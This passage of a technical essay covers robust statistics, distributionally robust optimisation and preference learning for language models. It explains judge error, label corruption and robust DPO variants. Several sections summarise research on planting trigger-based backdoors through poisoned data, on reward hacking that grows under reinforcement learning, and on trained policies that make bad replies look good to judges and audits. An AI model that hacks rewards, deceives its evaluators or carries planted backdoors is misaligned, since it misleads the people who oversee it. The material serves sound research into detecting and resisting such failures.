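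When Landesberg and Narayan treated raw scores as outcomes, their 95% intervals contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions. After calibration, about 95% did. The improvement came partly from converting the scores to the right scale and partly from including uncertainty about the calibration curve. That uncertainty made up about 90% of the total variance when 5% of prompts had labels, so leaving it out would make the intervals less than a third as wide as they should be. With that 5%, or about 250 prompts, the method ranked pairs of policies correctly 99% of the time at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything.

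The curve fitted on the base model passed the audit for the clone, the premium model and the changed prompt. It failed for the unhelpful policy, whose labels averaged 0.31 below the prediction. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, eight labels give about an 80% chance of detecting an average error that large, but an average error of 0.03 would need nearly 800 labels for the same chance. A passed audit on a small sample therefore rules out only large average errors.

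### A policy trained against its own judge

Schultzberg says his strongest assumption is that past changes and the next one come from the same population. This may be roughly true for a prompt that an engineer wrote to help customers. Picking the best-scoring of fifty such prompts does not invalidate the prediction, because the prediction already takes the score into account, as Smith and Winkler's correction does, provided the normal model holds for unusually high scores.

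Training against the judge produces a different kind of change, because it raises the probability of whatever the judge rewards, including replies it overrates. In the example with a careful and a reassuring reply, light training at a pressure of 0.3 raises the share of reassuring replies from 10% to 13%. If we treat the judge's average score as a pass rate, it rises by 3 points, which is an ordinary result in the launch log. Schultzberg's rule would predict a gain of 0.28 points in solved problems, so the change would ship. The true effect is a loss of 1.5 points, five standard deviations below the average past effect.

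Training the assistant can also make the judge less accurate on the new version but not on the old one. Suppose the trained assistant learns to make bad replies look good, so the judge passes 20% of its bad replies instead of 5%. If its share of good replies falls 5 points, from 63% to 58%, its pass rate still rises 2 points, from 58.6% to 60.6%.

A company could treat training runs as a separate class and build a log of them. But each run is expensive, and developers often change the judge or the base model between runs. All the runs in the class would also need the same optimisation pressure. In the earlier example with a straight-line reward for reply length, the score rose at pressures of both 0.5 and 0.75, but the true value rose at 0.5 and fell at 0.75. A log of lightly trained versions would therefore predict the wrong sign for the effect on true value in a heavily trained one.

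An A/B test or an audit of the trained policy's own outputs avoids this problem because it measures the true objective again for each new policy, instead of relying on resemblance to earlier changes. Both therefore save less measurement than a validated surrogate would. An audit also depends on experts who can recognise a bad reply. If they rely on how a reply reads, as the raters in the support example did, their labels will contain the same error as the judge's scores, and the trained policy will pass the audit.

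## Robust estimation and corrupted data

Large datasets usually contain some wrong records, for example because a clerk misplaced a decimal point or a rater clicked without reading. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, looked at reports on engineering, medical and seismological data and concluded that 5 to 10% wrong values is normal. Robust statistics is the study of estimators whose results such records can't change much.

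One of Hampel's examples is a dataset, copied in textbooks for decades, on ten patients who each took two sleeping drugs. The difference in extra sleep between the drugs was 0 to 2.4 hours for nine patients and 4.6 hours for the tenth. The mean difference is 1.58 hours and the median is 1.30. If a clerk had typed 46 instead of 4.6, the mean would be 5.72 and the median would still be 1.30.

### Tukey's contamination model

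In 1960, John Tukey studied data from a mixture,

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the distribution that the analyst assumes, Q is a contaminating distribution, and ε is the contaminated share. Tukey let P be a standard normal distribution and Q a normal distribution three times as wide. With 10% contamination, the mean is only about 70% as efficient as the best available estimator, so it needs about 1.4 times as much data for the same accuracy.

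Peter Huber's version allows Q to be anything. The mean's bias is then ε times the mean of Q, which has no limit. The median's bias is greatest when all the bad values lie on one side. If they all lie far to the right, the median b must have half of the data below it, and all of that half comes from P. So (1 − ε)Φ(b) = ½, with Φ the normal distribution function as before, and

b = Φ⁻¹(1 / [2(1 − ε)]).

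With 10% contamination, b is about 0.14. It rises to 0.43 at 25%, 0.97 at 40% and 2.06 at 49%, and there is no bound once contamination reaches 50%.

Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, explains that no estimator has a smaller worst-case bias than the median, provided that adding a constant to all the data adds the same constant to the estimate. For example, two normal distributions with centres 0.28 apart can produce identical data once each has suitable 10% contamination. An estimator gives a single answer for those data, so it must be at least 0.14 away from one of the centres, however much data there is.

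### Huber's estimator, influence and breakdown

The median is wasteful when the data are clean, since its variance is 1.57 times that of the mean. Huber's compromise, from 1964, is the value T that minimises Σ ρ(xᵢ − T), with the loss function

ρ(t) = t²/2 if |t| ≤ k

ρ(t) = k|t| − k²/2 if |t| > k.

The loss is quadratic for ordinary observations and linear for distant ones. A very large k gives the mean, and as k shrinks to zero the estimate approaches the median. Huber assumed that the contamination is symmetric, so that it adds variance but no bias, and found the estimator whose worst-case variance is smallest. The best k solves

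1/(1 − ε) = 2Φ(k) − 1 + 2φ(k)/k,

where φ is the standard normal density. For ε = 10%, k is about 1.14. The table gives variances for large samples, multiplied by the number of observations.

| Estimator | Variance, clean data | Worst variance, 10% symmetric contamination | Largest influence | Breakdown point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 1.00 | unbounded | unbounded | 0 |
| Huber, k = 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.49 | 1.53 | ½ |
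| Median | 1.57 | 1.94 | 1.25 | ½ |

The last two columns use concepts that Hampel introduced. The influence function of an estimator T is

IF(x) = lim [T((1 − t)P + tδₓ) − T(P)] / t as t → 0,

where δₓ puts all its probability at x. It measures how fast the estimate moves as a tiny share of the data shifts to x. For the mean this is x − μ, where μ is the mean of P, so a distant value has a large influence. For the median of a standard normal it is 1.25 on one side and −1.25 on the other, however distant x is. Multiplying the largest influence by the contaminated share approximates the worst bias. For the median at 10% this gives 0.125, close to the exact 0.14.

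The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad values that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. A single bad value can do this to the mean. The median tolerates any share below half, and a mean taken after dropping the top and bottom 10% of the data tolerates 10%.

### Careless and malicious preference labels

A preference label takes only two values, so it cannot be an outlier in the way that 46 hours of sleep is. The table shows the fitted gap in score between two replies when an outside party supplies 10% of the comparisons and either 73% or 99% of honest raters prefer the first reply.

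| Source of the other 10% of labels | Gap if 73% prefer it | Gap if 99% prefer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest raters | 0.99 | 4.60 |
| A script that clicks at random | 0.88 | 2.77 |
| An attacker who always picks the second reply | 0.65 | 2.10 |

The first reply keeps the higher score in every case. The attacker can reverse the order only if fewer than 1/(2 × 0.9), or 55.6%, of honest raters prefer the first reply. This fraction also appears in the formula for the median's bias, because a majority vote is the median of labels coded 0 and 1.

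Careless labeling mostly increases the amount of data developers need. If each label flips at random with a known probability c, a true preference rate p is observed as q = c + (1 − 2c)p, and developers can solve for p. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions. Gains in the gold reward followed the same trend as with noiseless labels, though the fit was slightly looser. This was a mild test, since the Bradley–Terry model already allows for such noise.

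An attacker who can choose which labels to change is more dangerous. With control of 10% of all labels, they could falsify every comparison involving one kind of reply. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, let an attacker inspect the data and then change a share ε of the labels. They assume that the true reward is a linear function of d known features. After n comparisons, the policy's shortfall in true reward is at most a constant times

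√ε + √(d/n).

More data shrinks the second term toward zero but does not reduce the first, the corruption term. With 1% corruption and 100 features, the two terms are equal at 10,000 comparisons, so further data can at most halve the bound. If the compared replies differ in every direction of the feature space, the corruption term improves from √ε to ε, or from 0.1 to 0.01 in this example. The bound's constant grows roughly exponentially with the largest possible reward, so the bound may be too loose to predict the actual error.

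The constant also depends on coverage. Two-stage training with a pessimistic reward estimate requires data that cover only the policy the developers want to match, while DPO requires data that cover every policy in the class. Zhou and colleagues found that when developers randomly flip labels to protect raters' privacy, the correction for those flips scales up the labels, including the attacker's if the attack came after the flips.

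*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) allows for an attacker who can alter the compared behaviour as well as the labels. Its remedy resembles a trimmed mean. The algorithm fits a reward model, drops the share ε of comparisons that are least likely under the model, refits, and repeats until the fit stops improving. The corruption term is close to ε with good coverage, but with weaker coverage it can be as large as ε^(1/4), or about 0.32 when 1% of the data is corrupted. *RoDiF* (2026) applies a similar idea to robot policies, which may disregard up to a set share of the labels.

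### Robust variants of DPO

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) derives influence functions for DPO and four of its variants. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to the recorded choice. DPO weights each label by 1 − p, so a label with p close to 0 gets nearly the full weight of 1. A label's influence is bounded, like an observation's influence on the median, but it doesn't shrink as the label becomes less probable under the model.

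Hampel suggested redescending estimators, whose influence returns to zero for very distant observations. None of the five DPO methods has this property, so Fujisawa and colleagues built one that does, Hölder-DPO. It multiplies the weight by a power of p, usually p².

| Probability p of the recorded choice | Weight in DPO | Weight in Hölder-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.081 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
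| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

In a comparison of Hölder-DPO with ordinary DPO, two models were trained with each method on a multilingual chat dataset with 40% of its labels flipped. GPT-4 then compared the models' replies with the dataset's preferred ones. The 8-billion-parameter model won 63.1% of comparisons after Hölder-DPO and 58.0% after DPO, and the 12-billion-parameter model won 64.7% and 60.2%, respectively. Even with 40% of the labels flipped, ordinary DPO was only about five points worse.

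Hölder-DPO estimated that about 25% of the labels in a widely used Anthropic dataset of human preferences were wrong. That estimate may include honest disagreement, because the method assumes that a correct model would give wrong labels a probability near zero. In the support example, 27% of honest raters prefer the careful reply, and the method could mistake their valid labels for noise. It could do the same with the 20% of users who want to hear about Pell Grants. Honest disagreement could not arise in a controlled test on film reviews, because the researchers had labelled every pair by a fixed score and removed near ties before flipping any labels.

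Robust methods also do worse than ordinary ones when the data are clean, as with Huber's 8% increase in variance. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that ordinary DPO beat the robust methods when there was no noise. Fujisawa and colleagues similarly found that DPO trained on data with the suspect labels removed did better than Hölder-DPO trained on the original data.

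### Poisoned data with a trigger

The classical bounds go to zero as the contaminated share does. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Roughly the same number of malicious documents was enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The attack therefore still worked when the malicious share of the data was about 40 times smaller.

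This doesn't contradict the theory, because clean text rarely contains the trigger. Nearly all the training examples that do contain it are malicious, so the contaminated share on those inputs is far above one half.

Adding clean data can even strengthen a poisoning attack. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed a language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the original model trained only on these poisoned lists never answered in German. Another copy, trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

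Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on regression. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always occur together, and training tends to link the German to the task. The clean lists have the same task without the German, so the name becomes the better predictor of the German, and a name can occur in any conversation. An audit of the 5,000 lists alone would have found them harmless.

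### Optimisation raises the overrated share

In the contamination model, ε is fixed. Suppose the judge overrates a share ε of the base policy's replies by an amount γ and scores the rest correctly, and that the overrated replies are otherwise no better or worse than the others. The exponential tilt gives each overrated reply an extra factor of e^(βγ), so their share becomes

εe^(βγ) / (1 − ε + εe^(βγ)).

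The odds of an overrated reply rise by a factor of e^(βγ), and the share reaches one half when βγ = ln[(1 − ε)/ε].

| Share before optimisation | Share at βγ = 2 | Share at βγ = 4.6 | Share at βγ = 7 | βγ at which share is ½ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 45% | 92% | 99% | 2.2 |
| 1% | 7% | 50% | 92% | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 9% | 52% | 6.9 |

If the replies are all equally good, moving from 1% to 50% requires a KL divergence of only 1.6 nats, slightly more than best-of-ten sampling produces.

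These shares describe outputs sampled from the policy. The original training labels don't change, so a robust estimator fitted to them is as accurate on that data as before, but its errors matter more often once the policy is optimised. With γ = 4.6, the judge overstates the base policy's average score by 0.046 and, at β = 1, the optimised policy's by 2.3. Labels on the base policy's outputs would mostly miss the overrated replies, a problem that Dandapanthula and colleagues address with envelope sampling.

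The labels can get worse later if the company collects new comparisons from the optimised assistant and its raters overrate the same replies. Comparisons between an overrated reply and a sound one then rise from about 2% of the data to 50%. If raters get most of those wrong, the corrupted share approaches the median's breakdown point of 50%.

Using the median score of several judges delays the problem. Suppose five judges each overrate 10% of replies, with independent errors. The median overrates a reply only when at least three judges do, which happens for 0.86% of replies. Overrated replies then make up half of the output at βγ = 4.75 instead of 2.2, so the company can optimise about twice as hard before reaching that point. The median doesn't help if all the judges make the same mistakes.

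The formula also assumes that γ is the same for every overrated reply. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a more general condition: a trait becomes more common under the tilt if replies with the trait have a higher average of exp(βr) than replies without it, where r is the reward. The same trait can become less common at one value of β and more common at another. Suppose that 10% of replies flatter the user before the tilt. Of these, 99% score −1 and 1% score 5, while all other replies score 0. The share of flattering replies falls to 7% at β = 0.5, but rises to 17% at β = 1 and 96% at β = 2. Someone who tested only β = 0.5 would conclude that optimisation reduces flattery.

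Experiments show similar growth from a small share of exploits in the training data. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested eight models on a reward that they could exploit without solving the task, and only two learned to do so. It also tested models first trained on about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which contained such exploits. These models hardly ever cheated at first, but they learned to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two of them ended with cheating rates above 96%. Under the tilt, going from 1.2% to 96% would take a βγ of about 7.6.

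Reinforcement learning can only reward an exploit that the policy tries. In coding tasks, *SimHack* (2026) found that sampling more attempts per prompt can make reward hacking start earlier. If one attempt in 1,000 contains an exploit, the chance of sampling at least one exploit is 0.8% with eight attempts and 6.2% with 64.

### When the extreme observation is the important one

Robust estimators describe the bulk of the data, which is sometimes the wrong target. Suppose 999 of 1,000 support replies are worth €1 each, and one tells a customer to wipe a disk, at a cost of €5,000. The mean is a loss of about €4 per reply, but the median is a gain of €1, and so is the mean after dropping the top and bottom 1%. Hampel warned that robust methods are unsuitable when an analyst wants the mean of a quantity that really does vary widely, such as income.

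Hölder-DPO can also discount a correct label because few raters agree with it. If one rater in 100 notices that a popular reply is dangerous, and the model has learned the majority view, Hölder-DPO gives that rater's label a weight of 0.0001, whereas DPO would give it 0.99. Distributionally robust optimisation usually gives more weight to the worst cases instead.

However, giving the worst cases more weight makes false labels more harmful. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a learner that tries to do well in the worst share α of outcomes when an attacker flips up to C labels. The attacker's contribution to the paper's bound on the learner's total loss is proportional to C/α, so it is 100 times as large for the worst 1% as for the overall average (α = 1). If 50 of 10,000 labels are false, they could make up half of the 100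 labels that concern the worst 1% of replies.

The usual reply is that a robust method need not discard any data. Hampel recommended setting outliers aside, reporting them and treating them separately. A robust fit also makes outliers easier to find, because they distort the mean and standard deviation used in an ordinary check. In the sleep data, 4.6 hours is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a rule that flags values more than three standard deviations away would miss it. It would miss even 46 hours, since no value in a sample of ten can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean. If we measure from the median instead, and estimate the standard deviation from the median distance to it, 4.6 hours is 5.6 standard deviations away.

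Preference data allow the same kind of check. In the film-review test with 40% of the labels flipped, Hölder-DPO flagged about 2,400 of 10,000 pairs, and 93% of those had been flipped. With p⁶ instead of p², it flagged about 4,100, of which 83% had been flipped. This raised the share of flipped labels it caught from 55% to 86%. A company could have experts read the flagged pairs and keep any label from a rater who had spotted a real danger.

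Experts can only review what the company has collected. If one reply in 1,000 is disastrous, a random sample of 1,000 replies has a 37% chance of containing none.

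## Distributionally robust optimisation

Robust statistics limits the influence of records that look wrong. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) accepts the records and guards against a future population that differs from them. Let ℓ(x, Z) be the loss from decision x when an uncertain quantity takes the value Z. The decision maker solves

min over x of max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ℓ(x, Z)],

where 𝒫 is the ambiguity set. The chosen decision is the one with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Kuhn and colleagues note that using the most favourable distribution instead gives many of the estimators of robust statistics.

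### Scarf's newsvendor

In Scarf's 1958 problem, a newsvendor who knows only the mean m and standard deviation s of demand buys papers in advance and gets nothing for unsold copies. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, restate his solution. If k is the profit on a sold copy as a share of its price, the best order is

m + (s/2)(2k − 1)/√(k(1 − k)) if k > s²/(m² + s²), and otherwise 0.

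In the table, the mean and standard deviation of demand are both 50. The last column gives the best order for a newsvendor who knows that demand is exponential.

| Cost as share of price | Scarf's order | Order for exponential demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0 | 26 |
| 40% | 60 | 46 |
| 10% | 117 | 115 |
| 1% | 296 | 230 |

Scarf's newsvendor orders nothing when a copy costs 60% of its price, because one distribution with the right mean and variance has no buyers on half of all days and 100 on the other half. Under that distribution, a copy earns half its price on average, which is less than it costs.

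Critics object that real demand never looks like this. Das and colleagues reply that the order quantity matters, not the distribution used to derive it. Scarf's order quantities are also optimal for a single fixed distribution, whatever the item costs. In this example, demand under that distribution is zero half of the time and otherwise has a tail so heavy that its variance is infinite. Das and colleagues also found that robust orders did better than ordinary ones when they mixed a little heavy-tailed demand into a standard distribution and the profit margin was high.

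### Moments, divergences and distances

Scarf's set fixes the mean and variance of the distribution. With more data we can estimate both more precisely, but the set still contains the two-point distribution, even when past sales clearly rule it out. Kuhn and colleagues describe two kinds of set that can shrink as data accumulate. A divergence set contains every distribution within some radius of a reference, usually the observed data. A Wasserstein set does the same, but measures distance by how much probability has to move and how far.

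The distributions in a KL ball can only reweight outcomes that the reference already contains. If a company has seen replies of 100 and 200 words, no KL ball around those data includes a distribution with 400-word replies. A Wasserstein ball with a radius of 10 words does, because moving 5% of replies from 200 words to 400 shifts the distribution by a distance of 0.05 × 200 = 10 words.

### The worst case in a KL ball

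Let Z be the loss from a fixed decision, P₀ the reference distribution and E₀ its expectation. The set contains every P with KL(P‖P₀) ≤ ρ. For any λ > 0, let P_λ be the exponential tilt of P₀ towards high losses, proportional to P₀ exp(Z/λ). Writing out KL(P‖P_λ) and rearranging gives, for every P,

E_P[Z] = λ ln E₀[exp(Z/λ)] + λ KL(P‖P₀) − λ KL(P‖P_λ).

Inside the ball, the middle term is at most λρ, and the last term can only lower the total. So every λ gives an upper bound on the worst case. If P_λ lies at a distance of exactly ρ, choosing P = P_λ reaches the bound. Therefore

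worst case = min over λ > 0 of {λ ln E₀[exp(Z/λ)] + λρ}.

Hu and Hong (2013) derive this with Lagrange multipliers in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*. The result replaces a search over all distributions with a search over one number.

Suppose an assistant leaves 30% of tickets unsolved and each unsolved ticket counts as a loss of 1. With ρ = 0.087, the minimum is at λ = 1.18 and the worst case is 50% unsolved. The worst-case distribution is an exponential tilt with pressure 1/λ, so it overweights unsolved tickets just as a trained policy overweights replies with high rewards. This method has the same weakness as a KL penalty on a policy. Hu and Hong show that if the loss has a heavy right tail, the worst case is infinite for any radius above zero.

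### The chi-squared ball and its guarantee

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, use the chi-squared divergence ½E₀[(L − 1)²], where L is the ratio of the new probability of an outcome to its old one. A change of distribution raises the expected loss by E₀[(L − 1)(Z − E₀Z)]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(2ρ) times the standard deviation of Z for any distribution within radius ρ, so

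worst case = mean + √(2ρ × variance).

With a mean loss of 1, a variance of 4 and ρ = 0.02, the worst-case mean loss is 1 + √0.16 = 1.4. Kuhn and colleagues define the divergence without the factor of ½, so the same radius gives 1.28. The formula is exact if no loss is more than √(variance/(2ρ)) below the mean, a distance of 10 in this example. Otherwise the formula overstates the worst case, because reaching the value it gives would require negative probabilities.

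For n observations, Duchi and Namkoong set the radius to ρ/n. They prove that for bounded losses, with probability at least 1 − C₁e^(−ρ), the true expected loss of the robust decision exceeds its calculated worst case by at most C₂ρ/n, where C₁ and C₂ depend on the problem. Smith and Winkler showed that the decision with the lowest observed average loss usually has a higher true expected loss than that average, and the variance term allows for this.

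Suppose decision A has an average loss of 1.00 with variance 4, and decision B has 1.05 with variance 0.25. With ρ = 3 and 1,000 observations, the worst-case average losses are 1.15 for A and 1.09 for B, so the robust choice is B. With 100,000 observations they are 1.02 and 1.05, so the robust choice becomes A.

Adding a variance penalty directly often produces an objective with several local minima. The worst case over the ball is convex whenever the loss is, so standard algorithms can minimise it. However, the robust method adds a bias of order √(ρ/n) in classical problems where ordinary estimation already works well. In Duchi and Namkoong's classification experiments, the robust method did better on rare classes and slightly worse on common ones.

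### The radius is a judgement

Duchi and Namkoong's guarantee concerns sampling error, so it assumes that future cases come from the same population as the data. Protecting against a changed population requires a radius that stays fixed as the sample grows, and the old data cannot show how large it should be. Hu and Hong admit that there may be no practical guidelines for choosing it.

A company can instead calculate how large a change in the ticket mix would reverse its decision. Suppose human agents leave 40% of tickets unsolved whatever the mix, and the assistant leaves 30% unsolved on the current mix. The assistant's worst-case rate stays below 40% up to a KL radius of 0.023. Someone still has to judge whether a change of that size is likely, but they don't have to pick a radius first.

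A radius that is too large makes decisions overly cautious, as with the newsvendor who orders nothing. One remedy is to minimise the worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best decision under a given distribution. *A Unified Framework for Generalized Moment Problems* (2022) traces this remedy to criticism of Scarf's model, and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies it to language models. Suppose a company's current assistant is worth 1 under both of two plausible reward models, while a new one is worth 0.9 under the first and 5 under the second. Under the worst-case rule, the company keeps the current assistant. Under the regret rule, it switches, because keeping the current assistant could mean a regret of 4, while switching could mean a regret of at most 0.1. By switching, the company gives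 up the guarantee of getting at least 1.

### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, found a more basic problem. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the worst distribution in a divergence ball moves weight from correct cases to errors. For a given ball, the amount it can move depends only on the overall error rate. With a KL radius of 0.087, an error rate of 30% becomes 50% and one of 20% becomes 38%. Classifiers therefore rank the same by worst-case error as by ordinary error, except that all those whose worst case reaches 100% tie. An assistant that fails on 20% of tickets ranks above one that fails on 30%, even if that 20% consists of every ticket in Spanish.

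The smoother losses that developers train classifiers on, such as the logistic loss, do not solve the problem. Hu and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, robust training has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the original population. With limited data and two classes, any solution of robust training is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers. Regression is different because analysts usually judge a regression model by the loss they train it on, so a steeper loss can make the model more robust.

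Hu and colleagues' remedy lets only the proportions of chosen groups change, while the cases within each group stay the same. The table gives error rates on two of their datasets, where the groups are the classes. In the worst-case columns, the class proportions can shift within a KL radius of 0.5.

| Training method | Adult, ordinary | Adult, worst case | Letter, ordinary | Letter, worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
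| Ordinary | 15.3% | 30.4% | 14.3% | 36.6% |
| Robust, any reweighting | 15.4% | 30.4% | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Robust, groups only | 18.7% | 19.1% | 19.3% | 22.5% |

The group method had a lower worst-case error than ordinary training in 11 of 12 comparisons, but it usually made more errors on the original population. The models were linear, and the group method had been trained for the same worst case used in the comparisons.

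The negative result also applies to a reward model judged by the share of comparisons it ranks correctly, but not to the use of that model's scores in an exponential tilt, which depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their ranking.

### Group DRO

Group DRO minimises the training loss of whichever group is doing worst. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that it fails in large neural networks without strong regularisation. A large network can fit every training example, so the worst group's training loss is already near zero even when the network does poorly on new examples from that group. With a stronger penalty on the weights or early stopping, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, and average accuracy stayed high.

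Later tests mostly use group DRO as a baseline. A common alternative is to retrain only a network's last layer on data with balanced groups. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes this as matching or beating DRO with less effort, but finds that networks still relied on some misleading features. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) finds instead that group DRO generally corrected more, though it took longer and sometimes reduced accuracy in the majority groups. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports that its own method outperformed both on four image datasets. The rankings depend on the datasets and tuning. Group DRO also needs someone to name the groups in advance, so it won't protect the Spanish tickets if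 nobody at the company thinks of language as a grouping.

### Uncertainty about the reward

All of these sets vary how often cases occur, but not the loss of each case. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) applies the idea to language models by letting the mix of prompts vary. This could help an assistant if difficult tickets are more common after launch than in training. It does not help if the judge scores reassuring replies higher on every ticket, because those replies will score higher under every mix in the set.

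*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the alternative of judging a policy by the worst plausible reward model. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* gives a reason to focus on preferences: more data reduces uncertainty about prompts and responses, but probably not the uncertainty in human preferences. It is difficult to choose a set of rewards that includes the true one but not so many others that no policy looks acceptable.

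### A KL penalty as protection against reward changes

Developers who use a KL penalty have already chosen such a set, perhaps without knowing it. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that the penalised objective equals the lowest average reward that a policy π could get if an imagined adversary lowered the reward of each reply y by Δ(y), subject to

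Σ π₀(y) exp(βΔ(y)) ≤ 1.

A negative Δ raises the reward. For a single reply, the proof is short. By Jensen's inequality,

E_π[βΔ − ln(π/π₀)] ≤ ln Σ π₀ exp(βΔ) ≤ 0,

so the adversary can lower the average reward by at most KL(π‖π₀)/β, which is exactly the penalty. The choice Δ = (1/β) ln(π/π₀) reaches this limit. If the true reward lies in the set, the policy's true average is at least the value of the penalised objective. Brekelmans and colleagues extend the result to tasks with many steps and to other divergences.

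In the example with a careful and a reassuring reply, the penalised objective at β = 2 is 0.25. The adversary's best response is to make both replies worth 0.25, which lowers the reassuring reply from 1 and raises the careful one from 0. The true solve rates, 75% for careful replies and 25% for reassuring ones, also satisfy the constraint, so the guarantee holds. The optimised assistant solves 52% of problems, which is well above the guaranteed 25% but below the 70% it solved before optimisation.

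The guarantee can't rule out this kind of decline. Jensen's inequality also shows that the constraint forces the average of Δ under the base policy to be zero or less, so every changed reward in the set gives the base policy a higher average than the original reward did. The set therefore excludes any change that moves value from one reply to another while keeping the base policy's average the same. The company should worry about such changes because the judge's scores fix only the differences between replies, not their overall level. If we subtract 0.6 from both solve rates so that the base policy averages 0.10, as it does on the judge's scores, the sum in the constraint is 2.2 and the true values fall outside the set.

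The set also limits how much the judge can overrate any one reply, because the constraint implies that Δ(y) is less than ln(1/π₀(y))/β. At β = 2, this allows a cut of up to 1.15 for a reply that the base policy writes 10% of the time, and 6.9 for one that it writes once in a million. If errors follow a power law with k = 3, a one-in-a-million error could be around 100, far above the limit of 6.9. The set shrinks as β rises, so developers who optimise harder have less protection.

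### Robust preference optimisation

Recent methods define their uncertainty sets explicitly. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) allows for errors in how raters rank a list of replies. The worst-case ranking is the reverse of the model's current one, so training doesn't need to search all 40,320 orderings of eight replies. *TPO* (2026) guards against changes in labels, prompts and groups at once. To protect against wrong labels, it adds a penalty that stops training from widening the gap between two replies without limit.

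Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, apply divergence sets to the losses on short spans of text, which puts more weight on the difficult parts of an answer. Their method scored 4.4 percentage points higher than its non-robust version on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 and 2.7 points higher on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. A program can check the answers in both benchmarks, so the gains are evidence that the method improves reasoning on difficult problems, but not that it protects against raters or judges who prefer the wrong replies.

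### Robust surrogate markers

*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to clinical trials. A randomised trial shows the joint distribution of surrogate and outcome with treatment and without it. Nobody observes the same patient under both conditions, so it is unknown how a patient's results with treatment depend on their results without it. The paper's ambiguity set includes every plausible form of that dependence.

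Let Δ_S and Δ_Y be the treatment's effects on one patient's surrogate and outcome. The researchers look for a number b such that bΔ_S approximates Δ_Y. Its usefulness is the reduction in mean squared error compared with ignoring the surrogate:

R(b) = 2b E[Δ_S Δ_Y] − b² E[Δ_S²].

They use a maximin criterion, choosing the b that maximises the smallest R(b) in the set. Setting b = 0 always gives R = 0, so the smallest R(b) for the chosen b is never negative. The full method can also combine several surrogates and adjust for a different patient population.

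To see why b can shrink to zero, suppose surrogate and outcome have mean 0 and variance 1 in both arms, with a correlation of 0.5 within each arm. These data fit at least two possible worlds. In the first, every patient's outcome with treatment equals their surrogate without it, and their outcome without treatment equals their surrogate with it, so Δ_Y = −Δ_S. In the second, each surrogate value is minus the outcome under the other treatment, so Δ_Y = Δ_S. Any positive b makes predictions worse in the first world and any negative b does so in the second, so b = 0 has the best worst-case result. Liu and colleagues exclude perfect dependence, but nearly perfect dependence is still allowed and leads to the same answer. Baseline information such as age can narrow the set of possible worlds, since it predicts a patient's results under both treatments.

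If the worst-case R is positive, the product of bΔ_S and Δ_Y has a positive average for every dependence in the set. The surrogate paradox is still possible. For example, if b is positive, the average effects are +1 on the surrogate and −1 on the outcome, and the individual effects have a covariance of 3, the average of Δ_S Δ_Y is +2. A worst case of zero doesn't prove that the surrogate is bad. In simulations with little baseline information, a method that assumed independence between the two arms could do worse than ignoring the surrogate, while the robust b stayed near zero. When independence was close to the truth, that method sometimes predicted better than the robust one.

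Liu and colleagues also used kidney trials to test whether a change in filtration rate at 18 months can stand in for the change at two years. They learned b from each of three trials and predicted the effect in a fourth, where the direct estimate was 1.66 with a standard error of 0.72.

| Source trial | Patients | Robust b | b assuming independence | Robust prediction | Prediction assuming independence |
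| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MDRD-A | 584 | 1.398 | 1.391 | 2.34 | 2.33 |
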